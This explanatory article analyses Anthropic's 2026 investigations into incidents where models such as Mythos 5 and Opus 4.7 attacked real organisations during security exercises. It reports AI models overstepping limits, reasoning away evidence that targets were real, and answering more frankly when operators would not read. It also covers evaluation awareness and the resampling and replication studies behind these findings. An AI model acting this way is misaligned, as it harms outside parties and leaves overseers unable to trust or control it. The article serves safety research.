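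By 31 August Anthropic was blaming both its security practices and two problems in the models (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). On 9 September it added a fourth incident, from January, and described the two problems in detail in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). One was biased reasoning, a tendency to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic still believed that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated test. That month The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still explained the incidents much as Anthropic had in July, as the result of a model believing false information about its environment.

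### Doubting the models' own explanations

The July diagnosis depended on the models' written reasoning, in which they often called the internet a simulation. An honestly mistaken model would write that, but so would a model that had reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion. The statement therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and can't be used to distinguish the two. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

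To check the reasoning, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5, one of the company's most powerful models, each piece of evidence from its run by itself. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as coming from real systems at only 1% of its steps. It had treated the evidence as part of the simulation at 72% and ignored the question at the rest. For an internal research model involved in another incident, the corresponding figures were 66% and 31%.

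The comparison is slightly unfair, because the copies hadn't seen the instruction saying there was no internet access, which was a good reason to expect a simulation. But evidence to the contrary should eventually have outweighed that instruction. If the instruction justified odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each realistic piece of evidence was twice as likely in a real system as in a simulation, seven independent pieces would make a real system more likely. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, so it had plenty of chances to reconsider, even if most of its evidence was repetitive.

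The model's answers also varied with things that had no bearing on the truth. Researchers paused the record at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. It said they might in 13% of its answers normally, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read. When it acknowledged some possibility of harm and the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the acknowledgement in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

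Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. At 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the translation contained a sign that the environment was real. These translations can contain fabricated content, and the company treats the result as weak evidence. Researchers have more practice interpreting a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, so the company still trusts these more than newer methods.

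### Re-running the incidents with altered evidence

Resampling means re-running a model many times from the same point to see how often it does the same thing. The researchers cut each record off just before an important decision, changed one piece of the evidence, and let the model continue. A second model then classified what the first one did. Most people investigating a failed model can't do this. For example, nobody can re-run the winter of 2012–13 with Google's old search page to see whether Flu Trends would have done better.

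The July diagnosis was that Mythos 5 acted because it thought its target was simulated. If that was right, stronger signs of a real target should have made it stop more often. The table shows the share of re-runs in which each model went ahead.

| Model | Record unaltered | Stronger signs that the target was real | Plain statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 45% | About 45% | 0%, when told that the target was real |
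| Opus 4.7 | 69% | 67% | 0%, when told that access was prohibited |
| Internal research model | 94.5% | Not reported | 0%, when its reasoning was made to begin by saying that the target was real |

With the stronger signs, Mythos 5 said in about 88% of re-runs that the target might be real, up from 11%, but it went ahead about as often. Its stated doubts therefore had little effect on its actions until someone removed the doubt altogether. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan in 22% of re-runs.

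This looks more like recklessness than an honest mistake. When asked at one point how likely it was that its target was real, Mythos 5 answered 5%. At that probability, carrying on makes sense only if harming a real organisation is less than 19 times as bad as giving up on an exercise. But a plain statement did stop the original plan, which counts against the worse explanation that the model didn't care whether it harmed real people.

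Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, so more evidence that the company was real made no difference. With a notice that access was not permitted, the model went ahead in 23% of re-runs, down from 69%, and in nearly all of that 23% it only read information. It questioned its permission unprompted in 1.5% of re-runs, but when researchers asked who had given it permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not allowed.

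They also tried reminding Mythos 5 which systems the exercise covered. It stopped in 90% of re-runs when the reminder came immediately before the decision, but in only 40% when it took three more steps between the reminder and the decision. Anthropic suspects that a model's recent actions create momentum that also biases how it interprets new evidence.

Resampling also has weaknesses. An edited record may be unusual input for the model, and a re-run that starts late keeps any mistakes the model had already made. Re-runs from one moment are also closely related, so a thousand of them provide a lot of evidence about that moment but little about others. Comparisons between edited and unedited records are the most reliable part, because the classifying model's errors should affect both in much the same way.

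### A decision to stop that may have been luck

In July, Anthropic took some comfort from the newest of the three models in its report, an internal research model that eventually identified its target as a real company and stopped. Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases but thought the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better.

The researchers then re-ran the model from the point where it had stopped. It stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs, so the original decision may have been what Anthropic calls "a lucky outcome". The evidence still mattered, since the model never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one.

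How worrying the 5.5% is depends on whether successive decisions are independent. If the model has a separate 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it has a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500. If instead something fixed early in a run determines whether the model will ever stop, the chance may stay near 5.5% however long the run is. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth, but longer re-runs would help settle it.

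Newer models did not clearly do better at this point. Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14% of re-runs and Opus 5 in none, although both were generally more cautious at the other points the researchers tested.

Instructions that let the model abandon an impossible exercise without penalty worked much better. With them, the internal research model quit in every re-run, within four steps of losing its original target. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but another misconfiguration kept the exercise running. The operational explanation is strongest for that incident, which Anthropic has not studied in the same depth.

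### Replication in a simulation

Resampling starts from an incident that has already gone wrong. To find out how often models would reach that point from a fresh start, the researchers built exercises on a simulated internet. The exercises had no solution within the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

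If each figure comes from 150 runs, the gap between Mythos 5 and the two newer models is about ten standard deviations, so it isn't noise. But while the two newer models did better than Opus 4.8, which had a rate of 39%, they did worse than Opus 4.7 (22%), Opus 4.6 (21%) and Sonnet 5 (12%).

The percentages are hard to interpret. An automated auditor ran the exercises and tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had also correctly flagged something about the situation as fake. The replication therefore can't show what Mythos 5 would do if it were sure that its victims were real.

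Some evidence suggests that tests of this kind make models look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model what the test was for made a significant difference, but telling it that it was in a test did not. A model may do worse in a safety test because it mistakes the test for a hacking contest and acts as it would in one.

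Comparisons between models are uncertain for a related reason. Later models seem more likely to act differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's measure, this happened in 32% of audit records for Opus 5 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2. The post objects that the company has published little about whether this makes the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

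### Rare circumstances and a strong disposition

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of tests, training and other runs. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million, which might suggest that the models are very unlikely to behave like this.

The figure is really a product of two others:

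$$P(\text{incident})=P(\text{circumstances})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{circumstances})$$

The circumstances here include an open connection that the model has been told doesn't exist and, usually, an exercise it cannot complete. The second factor is the model's disposition, which could vary widely and still be consistent with seven harmful runs.

| Chance of harm in the circumstances | Runs needed to produce seven harmful ones | As a share of 481 million |
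|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9 | One in 53 million |
| 30% | 23 | One in 21 million |
| 1% | 700 | One in 690,000 |

The search therefore shows that the circumstances were rare, the disposition was weak, or both. The replication makes a weak disposition hard to believe, at least for Mythos 5, which leaves rare circumstances as the main reason for the low count. Anthropic has not said how many of the 481 million runs gave a model the opportunity. Without that number, a larger search would reassure us only about situations like those already searched. Even if this search had found no incidents, the rule of three would have put the rate below one in 160 million runs, which still would not have given a rate per opportunity.

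The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately supplied one of the missing circumstances, internet access, in a security exercise it ran 122 times across several models. In ten of the runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, or 21% (95% interval about 11% to 35%). If the 43 are part of the 122, the other models did so in one of their 79 runs.

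The rate is far below the replication's 82%, as one might expect without an auditor trying to provoke the model, but millions of times the rate in Anthropic's search. It is also ambiguous. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the testers had not told the models to stay off the internet and were unsure how far the models thought they were in a fictional test.

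The distinction matters because the two factors can change separately. Correct configurations make the circumstances rarer without changing the model. Giving more models long tasks and live connections makes the circumstances more common, so a model whose record looked excellent could then cause many incidents without having become any worse.

### A known fault or a new one

Anthropic calls the incidents serious but argues that they do not reveal a new kind of misalignment (a mismatch between what a model does and what its developers intend). Each involved a single copy of a model pursuing the exercise it had been given. The company found no coordination between copies, no goals beyond the exercise and no attempt to evade oversight. It had also reported milder cases before, such as Claude Fable 5 justifying price-fixing in a business test after calling the practice unethical.

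The best evidence for this view is that an existing kind of training reduces the fault. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. The version trained without these tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the range of earlier variation between runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving out the tasks was a mistake. The small regression had looked like noise, and employees' approval had again been misleading. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of the tasks averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst.

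If more of the same training can repair the fault, it looks more like a change in degree than a paradigm failure. But some of Anthropic's figures fit poorly with the idea that the incidents were only a more severe form of a known fault.

| Model | Training episodes with mild biased reasoning, late in training | Average biased-reasoning score in tests | Replication runs with severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
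| Opus 4.6 | 2.6% | About 5 to 6 | 21% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.0% | About 4 | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 1.7 | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 1.6 | 33% |

Late in training, Mythos 5 showed mild biased reasoning less often than the other three. It also had a better test score than Opus 4.6, yet it did severe harm about four times as often. Something besides biased reasoning must have set it apart. Recklessness is the obvious candidate, but that label could cover almost any harm a model does while working on its task. Anthropic found no single root cause and says it is unclear how the mild cases in training relate to the severe one.

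The company's pre-release tests also failed to predict the behaviour. A known fault should be easier to anticipate than a new one, but the company had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The assumption that its tests covered the conditions that mattered was false, however the fault is classified. The claim that no model tried to evade oversight is also slightly at odds with Mythos 5 being franker when it thought operators would not read its answer. The company says that effect is not large, and it found no evidence that the model was knowingly dishonest.

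### The October report, the risk rating and outside review

The September report described such behaviour as unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to attack anything. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions on access to data. Some involved websites of US government agencies. The company says these cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the earlier incidents. Even so, they make it harder to treat the tendency to push past limits as peculiar to hacking exercises. The replication study had already found something similar in ordinary programming tasks that no model could finish within the rules. Mythos 5 tried to exceed its limits in 59% of those runs and Mythos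 5.1 in none.

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the company's published rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". But the report covers the period up to 15 July, nine days before the company identified the first three incidents, so the change is poor evidence of how the incidents affected its view. The report's argument rests in part on the claim that expected harm is low both from known misalignment and from severe misalignment that is still unknown and appears only in some contexts. Before July, the behaviour of Mythos 5 arguably belonged in the second category. Calling it a known fault moves it to the first, and the estimate of harm there then has to allow for a more severe form than the company had seen.

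The only outside review of that rating so far is by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

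METR has also agreed to investigate the four incidents, with access to records from outside the period of the incidents and to staff who may share confidential information. In October Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). The first agreement was for eight weeks from September, with an option to extend, and the findings do not seem to have appeared by early December. That access might let METR count how many runs gave a model the same opportunity and how many of those ended without harm.
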